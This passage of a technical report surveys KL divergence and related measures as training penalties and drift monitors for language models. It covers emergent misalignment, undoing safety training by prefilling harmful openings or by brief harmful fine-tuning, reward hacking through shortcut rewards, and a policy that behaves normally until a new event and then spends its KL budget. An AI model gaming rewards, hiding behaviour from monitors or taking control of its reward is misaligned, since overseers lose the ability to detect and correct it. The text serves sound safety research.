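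*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain often behave badly in unrelated domains too. Such broad misbehavior is easier for a monitor to detect because it affects more of the prompts in a test set. Models can learn to misbehave only in the narrow domain, but the general solution, misbehaving across domains, is more stable and more efficient. The researchers' summary, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, shows that the narrow solution depended on KL regularization. When they removed it and continued training, the model returned to the general solution. A KL penalty can thus help confine harmful behavior to a narrow set of prompts, where an average over general prompts is least likely to show it.

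## How can small changes at each step produce a different outcome?

A KL of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens. Suppose a model writing a long review makes 1,000 independent choices between a favorable word and a neutral one. The base model picks the favorable word 50 percent of the time and the optimized model 57 percent, a KL of about 0.01 nats per choice. A reader could hardly tell the models apart from any one choice, but the chance that a review contains at least 535 favorable words rises from 1.5 percent with the base model to 99 percent with the optimized one.

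A single decision can change the outcome at an even lower average KL per token. Suppose the first token of a 1,000-token response determines whether the response is flattering or plain. As in the two-answer example, training raises the share of flattering responses from 1 to 50 percent, and changes nothing after the first token. The KL is 1.61 nats per response, or 0.0016 nats per token, which is less than a tenth of the 0.02 nats per token that rounding to an 8-bit format can produce by itself.

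Even the total KL doesn't limit how much two models can differ after a given prefix. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, using two models that differ only after one prefix, where the next-token KL is 1 nat. If the prefix has probability p, the total KL is p nats, which can be arbitrarily small. They also show that if no token has a KL above δ, the probability of any event in the first t tokens changes by at most √(tδ/2). With a KL of 0.0001 nats per token and 4,096 tokens, this bound still allows a change of 45 percentage points.

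### Safety training and the first few tokens

Safety training often works mainly by changing the first few words of a response, which can be enough to make a model look safe. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared open chat models with their base models. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, while its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started the base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1 percent, because the base model could already continue a refusal.

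The researchers also compared the chat and base models' next-token distributions at each position in harmful answers written by another model. The KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When they began the chat models' responses with part of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than 50 percent. Ordinary reverse KL would not reveal this weakness, because it is computed on the chat model's own responses, which nearly always open with a refusal.

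Fine-tuning can undo safety training through similarly local changes. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and the KL divergence from the original chat model rose most at the first few tokens. Averaging the divergence over a long answer would dilute this change.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for why training on written refusals changes the later tokens less. The push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Once a refusal is under way, the base model predicts much of the rest, so the push is smaller. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient nearly vanishes as p approaches 1, but in their measurements on two Llama models, p levelled off at around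 0.5. The push there is still half its maximum, so this can be only part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues add that people rarely write training examples that begin with harmful content and then turn into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal also gets almost no penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

Some newer methods change later tokens too. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization did. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for reasoning models, produced a high KL throughout responses to safety prompts but a very low one on general prompts. A monitor that used only general prompts would show almost none of that change.

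### A few decisive tokens in mathematical reasoning

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba found a similar concentration after training on problems with checkable answers. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions, named SimpleRL and DAPO after their training methods. At each token, it computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds log 2. The divergence was near zero at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and 83 percent for DAPO, which was trained without a KL penalty. On average, it was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again towards the end.

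To find out whether the remaining positions mattered, the team let one model write and had the other choose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Model that writes | Model that substitutes | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
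| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → below 8.5% |

Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader but still led the solution astray. A developer can find such positions from the stored divergence at each token, but not from the mean alone. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers, was less selective and changed far more positions.

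### From actions to visited states

An agent that acts in an environment can also drift through many small changes, because each action affects the situations it meets later. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study this with occupancy measures. An occupancy measure describes how often a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, reaches each state s and takes each action a there:

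μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E Σₜ γᵗ · 1[sₜ = s and aₜ = a].

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. An agent's average reward depends only on its occupancy measure.

Suppose a controller moves a dial up or down one position at each step, on a scale from 0 to 100. A move past either end leaves the dial where it is. The base policy moves up 50 percent of the time and the optimized policy 51 percent, so the KL divergence between their action distributions is only 0.0002 nats per step. In the long run, the base policy spends equal time at every position. Under the optimized policy, each position is 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 times as common as the one below it, which makes the top position 55 times as common as the bottom one. The share of time spent in the top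 20 positions rises from 20 to 56 percent. The KL divergence between the two distributions of positions is 0.49 nats, more than 2,000 times the divergence per step.

The dial takes several thousand steps to settle into this pattern, and over 5,000 steps the action KL adds up to 1 nat. In general, the chain rule and the data-processing inequality imply that the KL between occupancy measures can't exceed the discounted total of the action KLs. Monitoring the total would therefore have given a warning that was missing from the average. But the total can overstate the change in the dial's behavior. If the controller had two buttons with the same effect and training changed which one it pressed, the total action KL would keep growing while the dial behaved exactly as before.

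Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy KL equals the discounted total for a language model that writes a single response. The two are equal because the state is the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. The distinction between them matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where outcomes are partly random or several routes lead to the same state.

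### Why χ² divergence?

Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Optimization can break this correlation by taking the agent to states that the base policy rarely reaches. They prove a limit on the damage:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are measured from the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The χ² divergence is the average of μ_π/μ_π₀ over the optimized policy's states and actions, minus 1. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is D₂ = log(1 + χ²). Both divergences give more weight than KL does to behavior that is rare under the base policy.

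The proof standardizes both rewards and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the optimized policy can change that mean by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). If the proxy gains more than this, the true reward must also rise. In the dial example, χ² is about 1.1, so if r is 0.8, a proxy gain of more than 0.63 standard deviations guarantees a rise in true reward.

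Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can't give a similar guarantee. In their counterexample, an agent can leave one state for a worse one from which it never returns. The base policy leaves with probability 1 − γ at each step, and another policy with probability 2(1 − γ). As γ approaches 1, the average action divergence approaches zero, but the worse state's share of the time spent in the two states approaches one-half under the base policy and two-thirds under the other. The counterexample depends on averaging, because the discounted total of the action KL divergences does not approach zero.

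The χ² guarantee holds only if the optimized policy does nothing that the base policy never does. To use it, a developer also has to know or estimate the correlation with a true reward that is usually unavailable. In some environments, the bound never rises above zero even though a better policy exists.

### Five environments and four penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments, each with a proxy that training could exploit:

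- **Traffic:** The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Without a penalty, a car learned to block an on-ramp so that highway traffic could move faster.
- **Pandemic:** The agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy ignores the political cost of some decisions.
- **Glucose:** The agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin.
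- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants in a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered.
- **Chatbot:** A small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

The experiments applied KL and χ² penalties to action distributions and to occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

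| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

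Occupancy penalties helped most in the glucose environment. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Action penalties did no better than the base policy, while occupancy penalties reduced the health loss by about a third. The chatbot has no separate occupancy results because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent there.

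In traffic, the action penalties already achieved most of the improvement. A χ² penalty on states alone scored −2.18, worse than either action penalty. The researchers also used the true reward to select the best penalty strength, which a developer who has only the proxy cannot do.

### Estimating an occupancy divergence

A developer can read action probabilities directly from the policy, but no simple formula says how often a policy reaches each state of a complex environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the two policies' behavior apart:

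1. Run both policies and record the states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to recognize which policy produced each pair. Its log-odds estimate log(μ_π/μ_π₀).
3. Exponentiate the log-odds, average them over the optimized policy's behavior and subtract 1 to estimate χ².
4. Penalize the policy for visiting pairs with a high estimated ratio, update it, and start again.

In the glucose environment, the discriminator's output was close to the exact log-ratio. But classifiers can give very inaccurate ratios when two distributions barely overlap, and χ² magnifies the error. If the discriminator overestimates a log-ratio by 2, the ratio is too high by a factor of 7.4.

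To keep training stable, the researchers capped the penalty and left out the highest and lowest 1 percent of values when they estimated χ². If 1 percent of the optimized policy's behavior has become 1,000 times as common, that behavior adds about 10 to χ², and the trimming could remove the entire contribution. That may be acceptable in training, where the policy still receives a capped penalty for each such action. But a monitor that trimmed values the same way could miss the rare behavior that χ² is good at exposing.

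### When the reference only imitates people

All these comparisons use the base model as the standard, but it only approximates the people whose text it learned from. The earlier example of an action that people never take but both models take 1 percent of the time follows a proof by Cohen and colleagues that KL violates the triangle inequality. Under that inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Here the route through the base model is short, but the direct KL is infinite.

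The problem also occurs when the probability is small but not zero. In the two-answer example, suppose that people give the flattering answer once in a million times, but the base model has learned to give it 1 percent of the time. When training raises the share to 50 percent, the monitor reads 1.61 nats, while the reverse KL from people is 6.21 nats. The KL of people from the base model, which training to predict text reduces, is only 0.01 nats.

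### Unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues also prove that a KL limit can become very weak in a new situation. They treat the base model as an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of how people act. A model written as a program of L bits starts with weight 2⁻ᴸ, and the imitator adjusts the weights as it observes people. Let E be an event that has not happened before, such as the clock reaching a certain year. The proof goes roughly as follows:

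1. Take any program in the imitator's collection. Alter it so that it makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts the actions of a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The alteration adds Δ bits, enough to describe E, the reward and the target level of reward. The altered program therefore starts with at least 2⁻ᐞ times the original's weight, where the exponent is −Δ.
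3. Before E, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data about people can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives at least a share 2^(−Δ) of its weight to the reward-seeking policy. The KL of that policy from the imitator is at most Δ · log 2 nats.

If Δ were 30 bits, the limit would be 21 nats for all of the agent's later actions combined, which averages 0.00002 nats per action over a million actions. An agent with a fixed KL budget could behave like the base model until E happens and use the budget then.

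More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event, would not be a better choice. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the reference imitates people perfectly. A finite KL at least rules out anything to which the reference gives zero probability.

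The Mixtral experiment, in which agents playing a teacher learned to stay silent, tests part of this argument. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but once an agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning, so they switched to a fixed total budget and let the agent's network set how much of it to use on each token.

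The 20-nat agents also changed from double to single line spacing. Like the switch to silence, this mostly added to the divergence only once, when the change was made. Single spacing left room for more replies, which increased the reward. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's teacher as more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agents in 96 percent of comparisons, and than the 10-nat agents in 71 percent. It rated the 10-nat agents as more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agents in 82 percent.

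This matches the pattern in the proof, where an initial increase in KL divergence is followed by simple behavior that adds little more. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether high-reward policies are simple in general. The theory is also far from practice, since no computer can run the ideal imitator and language models are not explicitly Bayesian. The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy exists within the KL limit, but not that training would find it. Such a policy is a safety concern only if getting nearly maximal reward is harmful, for example because the agent can get it by taking control of its own reward signal.

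### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a "pessimistic" imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 2 percent, 0.1 percent and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities can then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help.

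If the set contains a correct model of the people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. The KL from the imitator is then at least as large as the KL from the people, so limiting the KL from the imitator also limits the KL from the people. The chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time. But nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, so the researchers could not test it. They also expect staying close to human behavior to limit what a superhuman agent could achieve.

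*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use a reference policy. When an agent receives an unexpected reward, the method trains one copy of the agent with that experience and one without it. It discards the experience if the first copy scores lower under the agent's current estimate of future reward. In four grid environments and three simulated robot tasks, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method still needs an initial set of experience without reward hacking, which the researchers collected for the grid environments by removing the opportunity to cheat.

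## How well do the readings track damage in trained models?

KL tracks damage best among runs that start from the same model and train on the same task. It works poorly as a universal threshold because some harmful runs end with a lower KL than some useful ones.

The experiments behind this conclusion use KL in two ways. Some add it to the training objective as a penalty and check whether the model turns out better. Others test it as an alarm by checking whether it is higher in damaged models. A penalty can prevent damage even if no KL threshold separates good runs from bad ones. It can also be too weak to help while KL rises far above normal.

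### Reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran an experiment that much later work builds on. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead to label the data for smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized language models against the proxies. As KL divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell.

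With d = √KL, where KL is the reverse KL, these curves fitted the gold score relative to the starting model:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and change with the size of the proxy reward model, so the gold score does not always peak at the same divergence. The decline after the peak also depends on the method. According to the formulas, a gold score that peaks at 10 nats returns to its starting level at 40 nats for best-of-n and at 74 nats for reinforcement learning.

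Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so the same KL reflected different amounts of optimization under the two methods. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was similar to that of stopping early.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimization and related methods. Other work has qualified the curves. The best-of-n KL values come from the log n formula, which gives only an upper bound, and heavy-tailed rewards need not follow a square-root law. According to Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, automatic checks of correctness are much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models.

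### KL on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

Training can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task.

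The best predictor of forgetting was forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task, so a developer can compute it without data from the old tasks. For the language models, a quadratic fit of forgetting against this KL had an R² of 0.71.

The better-known figure of 0.96 comes from a toy experiment. A three-layer network learned to classify pictures of clothes and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It could name any digit of the right parity, so many different output distributions were fully correct. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. They compared several predictors in this setting:

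| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (best of three measures) | 0.58 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations (better of two measures) | 0.55 |

Reverse KL, the usual dashboard reading, did almost as well as forward KL. But the network had only ten possible outputs, so the researchers could compute every divergence without the sampling problems that arise with text. The table therefore doesn't show how the predictors would rank for a language model. Lambert quotes 0.96 in both the book and the lecture without mentioning that it comes from the toy experiment.

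Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit for language models to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors of the fit average zero. The zero average is weak support, because the errors of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term average zero. The fit could also be weaker because KL accounts for less of the forgetting in larger models.

The toy experiment tested whether KL matters apart from the training method. It used labels that were always correct but as close as possible to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the distribution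 the model learns, not on the algorithm.

Later tests found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) estimated forward KL from 100 examples per model and found that it had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting across models, methods and datasets. A linear fit would therefore explain 27 percent of the variation in forgetting.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) taught new facts to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It compared KL per token on the training data with declines in instruction-following and mathematics performance. The correlation was moderately positive on the KUP dataset but often negative on BioASQ. Each correlation is based on only six runs, too few for even a correlation of 0.8 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The negative results therefore don't refute KL as a predictor of damage,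 but they give a developer little reason to reuse a KL threshold from one dataset on another.

### A second reward that crowds out correctness

Li, Woo and colleagues trained models on two rewards at once. On hard mathematics problems, one reward was for a correct final answer and the other was for a response of fewer than 200 tokens. A model could have earned both, because short correct solutions exist, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to write just a guess of about nine tokens. In a variant, the second reward was for any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5 percent of the problems.

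The table gives accuracy on 1,498 held-out problems after 500 training steps, where β is the strength of the KL penalty:

| Training | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answer | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| Correctness only | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| Both rewards, no penalty | 0.119 | 0.021 | 0.207 | 0.034 |
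| Both rewards, β = 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.017 | 0.203 | 0.020 |
| Both rewards, β = 1 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Gated reward | 0.282 | 0.314 | 0.438 | 0.510 |

The weak penalty made no clear difference, given the reported noise of about ±0.02. The strong penalty prevented the shortcut but also nearly all learning. The two strengths differ by a factor of 100, and a value between them might have done better.

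The gated reward solved most of the problem without a KL penalty. It gives no reward for a wrong answer, half the reward for a correct long one and the full reward for a correct short one. The smaller model's responses were a third shorter than with correctness training alone, and its accuracy was about three percentage points lower.

Comparing a trained model only with its starting point can hide damage. With the brevity reward, accuracy ended higher than it began but lower than in the model trained on correctness alone. Damage can also appear late. When the researchers trained the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on correctness and negative answers, its accuracy kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run and then collapsed to 0.044.

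### Choosing between rewards by their drift

The same researchers used KL to decide which reward to trust. A reward that a model can satisfy through an unusual shortcut should cause more drift than one that requires solving the problem. They trained a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measured its reverse KL per token on 256 held-out prompts, and chose the reward with the lowest reading. They tried this on mathematics and programming. In programming, the second reward went to programs that ran quickly or exited at once.

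| Model and second reward | Reverse KL: second reward | Reverse KL: correctness | Forward KL: second reward | Forward KL: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 3.47 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.7B, negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 1.7B, fast program | 0.82 | 0.069 | 0.50 | 0.097 |
| 1.7B, immediate exit | 1.11 | 0.069 | 0.50 | 0.097 |
| 4B, brevity | 4.18 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
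| 4B, negative answer | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 4B, fast program | 0.69 | 0.040 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| 4B, immediate exit | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.038 |

Reverse KL favored correctness in all eight comparisons. Forward KL tied in one and favored brevity over correctness in another. This fits the earlier Gaussian analysis, in which reverse KL responded more strongly to new behavior. The eight comparisons are not fully independent, because they involve only two models and four kinds of shortcut.

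No single threshold would have separated the useful training from the shortcuts, even for one model. The 4B model drifted by 1.01 nats per token when it learned to solve mathematics problems, but by only 0.69 and 0.82 when it learned the programming shortcuts. An alarm set at 0.9 nats would have stopped the useful training and allowed both shortcuts.

The choice also depends on dividing KL by length. At 3.47 nats per token, a nine-token guess has a total KL of about 31 nats. Correct solutions, which the paper describes as hundreds of tokens long, average 0.29 nats per token and exceed that total once they are longer than about 110 tokens. Using total KL, which Cohen and colleagues recommend for limiting an agent, would therefore probably have led to choosing the brevity reward.

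A shortcut can cause a large reading even if it is common in the base model. Before training, 64 percent of the programs the 1.7B model wrote already exited within 3 milliseconds. If that rate were the same for every problem, the model could have earned the reward every time with a KL of only 0.45 nats per response, by writing only those programs and keeping their relative proportions the same. Training moved it by 1.11 nats per token, so much of the drift must come from the particular programs it settled on.

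Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee a good reward. Their method assumes that at least one reward has no unusual shortcut. It also compares short trial runs after they finish, so it does not show whether KL would have given a warning before accuracy fell in the main runs.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehavior

When harmful training data from one field causes misbehavior in others, researchers call this emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful examples from each of four fields, with and without the penalty. A second language model then judged its answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field. Each figure comes from a single run:

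| Training data | Misaligned answers, general questions: no penalty → penalty | Misaligned answers, same field: no penalty → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty cut broad misbehavior by more than 90 percent in every case, but it cut harmful answers within the field by only 31 to 62 percent. A developer who tested the medical model on general questions would have seen few problems, although more than a third of its medical answers were still harmful.

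Penalizing changes in the model's internal activations had almost no effect on broad misbehavior. The most balanced method mixed 5 percent ordinary, harmless examples into the training data instead of penalizing drift. These examples were chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. This method reduced broad misbehavior by about 94 percent on average and still let the model learn unfamiliar tasks.

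The developer's choice of prompts for the penalty also matters. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods for preventing this kind of unwanted generalization. A simple KL penalty on examples of aligned behavior did better than more sophisticated methods, while just adding those examples to the training data was not enough. All seven methods still involved a tradeoff between capability and alignment. In the experiments on narrow misalignment described earlier, applying a penalty on prompts from other fields kept the model's bad advice confined to medicine.

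These results support using KL as a penalty, but Kaczér and colleagues did not test whether a KL reading could have warned of the broad misbehavior. Their figures set a minimum for that reading. The original model gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.08 percent of the time. By the data-processing inequality, a rise to 4.0 percent requires a reverse KL of at least 0.12 nats per response on those questions, and a rise to 26.3 percent requires at least 1.3 nats. The true values may be much higher, but if they are near these minimums, the harmless drift of ordinary training could easily hide them.

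Emergent misalignment may also be less stable than early reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse it almost immediately. Most of that effect came from a difference in response length between the two sets of training data. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign a model. A test of KL as an alarm would also need to equalize response lengths.

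### High readings without damage

Useful training can produce a very high KL. The 4B model that drifted by 1.01 nats per token was learning to solve problems, and full training on the same correctness-only reward raised accuracy from 5 to 50 percent. Responses averaged 310 tokens after that full run. At 1.01 nats per token, a response of that length has a KL of about 313 nats, more than 15 times the 20-nat cutoff that one team used to discard runs with repetitive text. Lambert also calls the OLMo-2-7B run healthy, although its KL rose along with the reward.

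Forward KL rises when a model loses a behavior, even if that behavior was a mistake. Suppose the base model answers wrongly half the time, and training reduces errors to 1 in 10,000 without otherwise changing the mix of answers. Forward KL is then 3.9 nats, and it rises to 6.2 if errors fall to 1 in a million. A developer who uses forward KL to watch for forgetting could mistake this improvement for a loss.

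A KL penalty can block useful changes for the same reason. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on algebra problems in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the three swapped versions, but with the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0 to 1 percent, the same as without training.

The penalty reduced performance much less on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model scored zero. Fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6 percent without the penalty and 44.6 percent with it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller model improved from 66 to 91 percent without a penalty and to 88 percent with one.

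Moya and colleagues prove that when an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers, no correction that relies only on the training record can guarantee, for every possible pattern of checker errors, that accepted errors become less common without also reducing correct answers. This includes KL penalties, because they use only the model's probabilities and the checker's verdicts.

Some developers have decided that the KL penalty's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Lambert describes this choice in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe leaves it out. The instabilities grew when a task took more than ten turns and were absent below five. The TMax researchers attribute them mainly to drift between the model in training and the copy generating its texts. KL from the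 original model does not measure this drift.

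## How can one check that a quiet monitor would have caught the drift?

A reading below the threshold is evidence against a drift only if the monitor would probably have raised an alarm if the drift had been present. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and 95 percent power against some drift, it stays quiet 5 percent of the time when the drift is present and 95 percent of the time when nothing has changed. A quiet reading then divides the odds of that drift by 19. With the same false-alarm rate but only 6 percent power, a quiet reading barely changes the odds.

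Monitors sometimes stay quiet during failures. In one run in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, small numerical differences between the generating and training programs caused the reward of Qwen3-1.7B to fall from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, while k1 and k3 estimates of the KL between successive versions of the model stayed close to those of a healthy run. Chauvin and colleagues report that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected the faults, even though they affected 16 percent of requests to one model at their peak.

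The checks below use one worked example. A developer compares each new checkpoint with the base model, using 3,000 answers from each and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The monitor is the unbiased estimate of MMD² on embeddings with 1,000 features. The kernel is the same as in the earlier 1,000-dimensional example, and the features are again independent and normally distributed for simplicity.

### Compare the base model with itself

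The developer first draws two separate sets of 3,000 answers from the base model, using the same prompts, sampling settings and software, and computes the reading. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution. In the example, the readings average zero with a standard deviation of 0.000011, so the alarm threshold is 0.000018.

A permutation test, which shuffles the labels on existing outputs, also gives a threshold, but it can't distinguish real drift from a difference between the programs that serve the base model and the new checkpoint. To expose such a difference, the developer can repeat the comparison, running one set of base outputs through the software that normally serves the new checkpoint. A measurement at the start of training covers the numerical part of the mismatch, but not the part caused by outdated parameters. Li and colleagues note that this second part grows with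 each update.

A monitor also needs to be tested under realistic conditions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compared each of five models with itself 1,000 times. It mixed the test prompts with real user traffic, because other requests in the same batch slightly alter a model's token probabilities. For live services, it had no unchanged copy to compare against. It flagged a change only when the reading rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed minimum. It found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints over four months, but no provider confirmed any of them, so the false-alarm rate and power there are unknown.

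For KL, a more useful baseline is the range of values from several training runs that the developer has examined and found harmless. Comparing two copies with the same parameters in the same program makes every log-ratio exactly zero, and KL already exceeds that after the first training update.

### Plant drifts of known size

Next, the developer creates a drift on purpose and counts how often the monitor flags it. The simplest way is to replace a share ε of the base model's answers with altered ones. MMD² is then ε² times what it would be if every answer were altered, by the mixture formula.

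The table shows power for two kinds of alteration. In one, every altered answer is the same template, which the base model never writes. In the other, the altered answers vary as much as ordinary ones, but their average lies one unit from the ordinary average in the embedding space, as might happen if only a dose changed.

| Share of altered answers (ε) | Power, repeated template | Power, subtle alteration |
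|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 42% | 5% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | above 99% | 10% |
| 20% | above 99% | 39% |
| 30% | above 99% | 89% |

At 80 percent power, the smallest detectable ε is about 0.75 percent for the template and 28 percent for the subtle alteration. A developer who planted only templates would greatly overestimate the monitor's sensitivity to subtle alterations.

Altering the model makes for a more realistic test than altering its answers. A system prompt that asks for flattery is an easy way to change the model's style, and a few steps of fine-tuning change it more broadly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* introduced a benchmark, TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or adding noise to them. The changes range from barely perceptible to destructive.

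The results are AUC scores. AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher reading than an unchanged one, so a useless monitor scores 0.5. Gao and colleagues' Hamming test scored 0.67 on TinyChange, while tracking the log-probabilities of a single token scored 0.92. When weights were removed, the Hamming test reached an AUC of 0.9 only after the model had lost half of them, while the log-probability method reached it after the model had lost about a thousandth.

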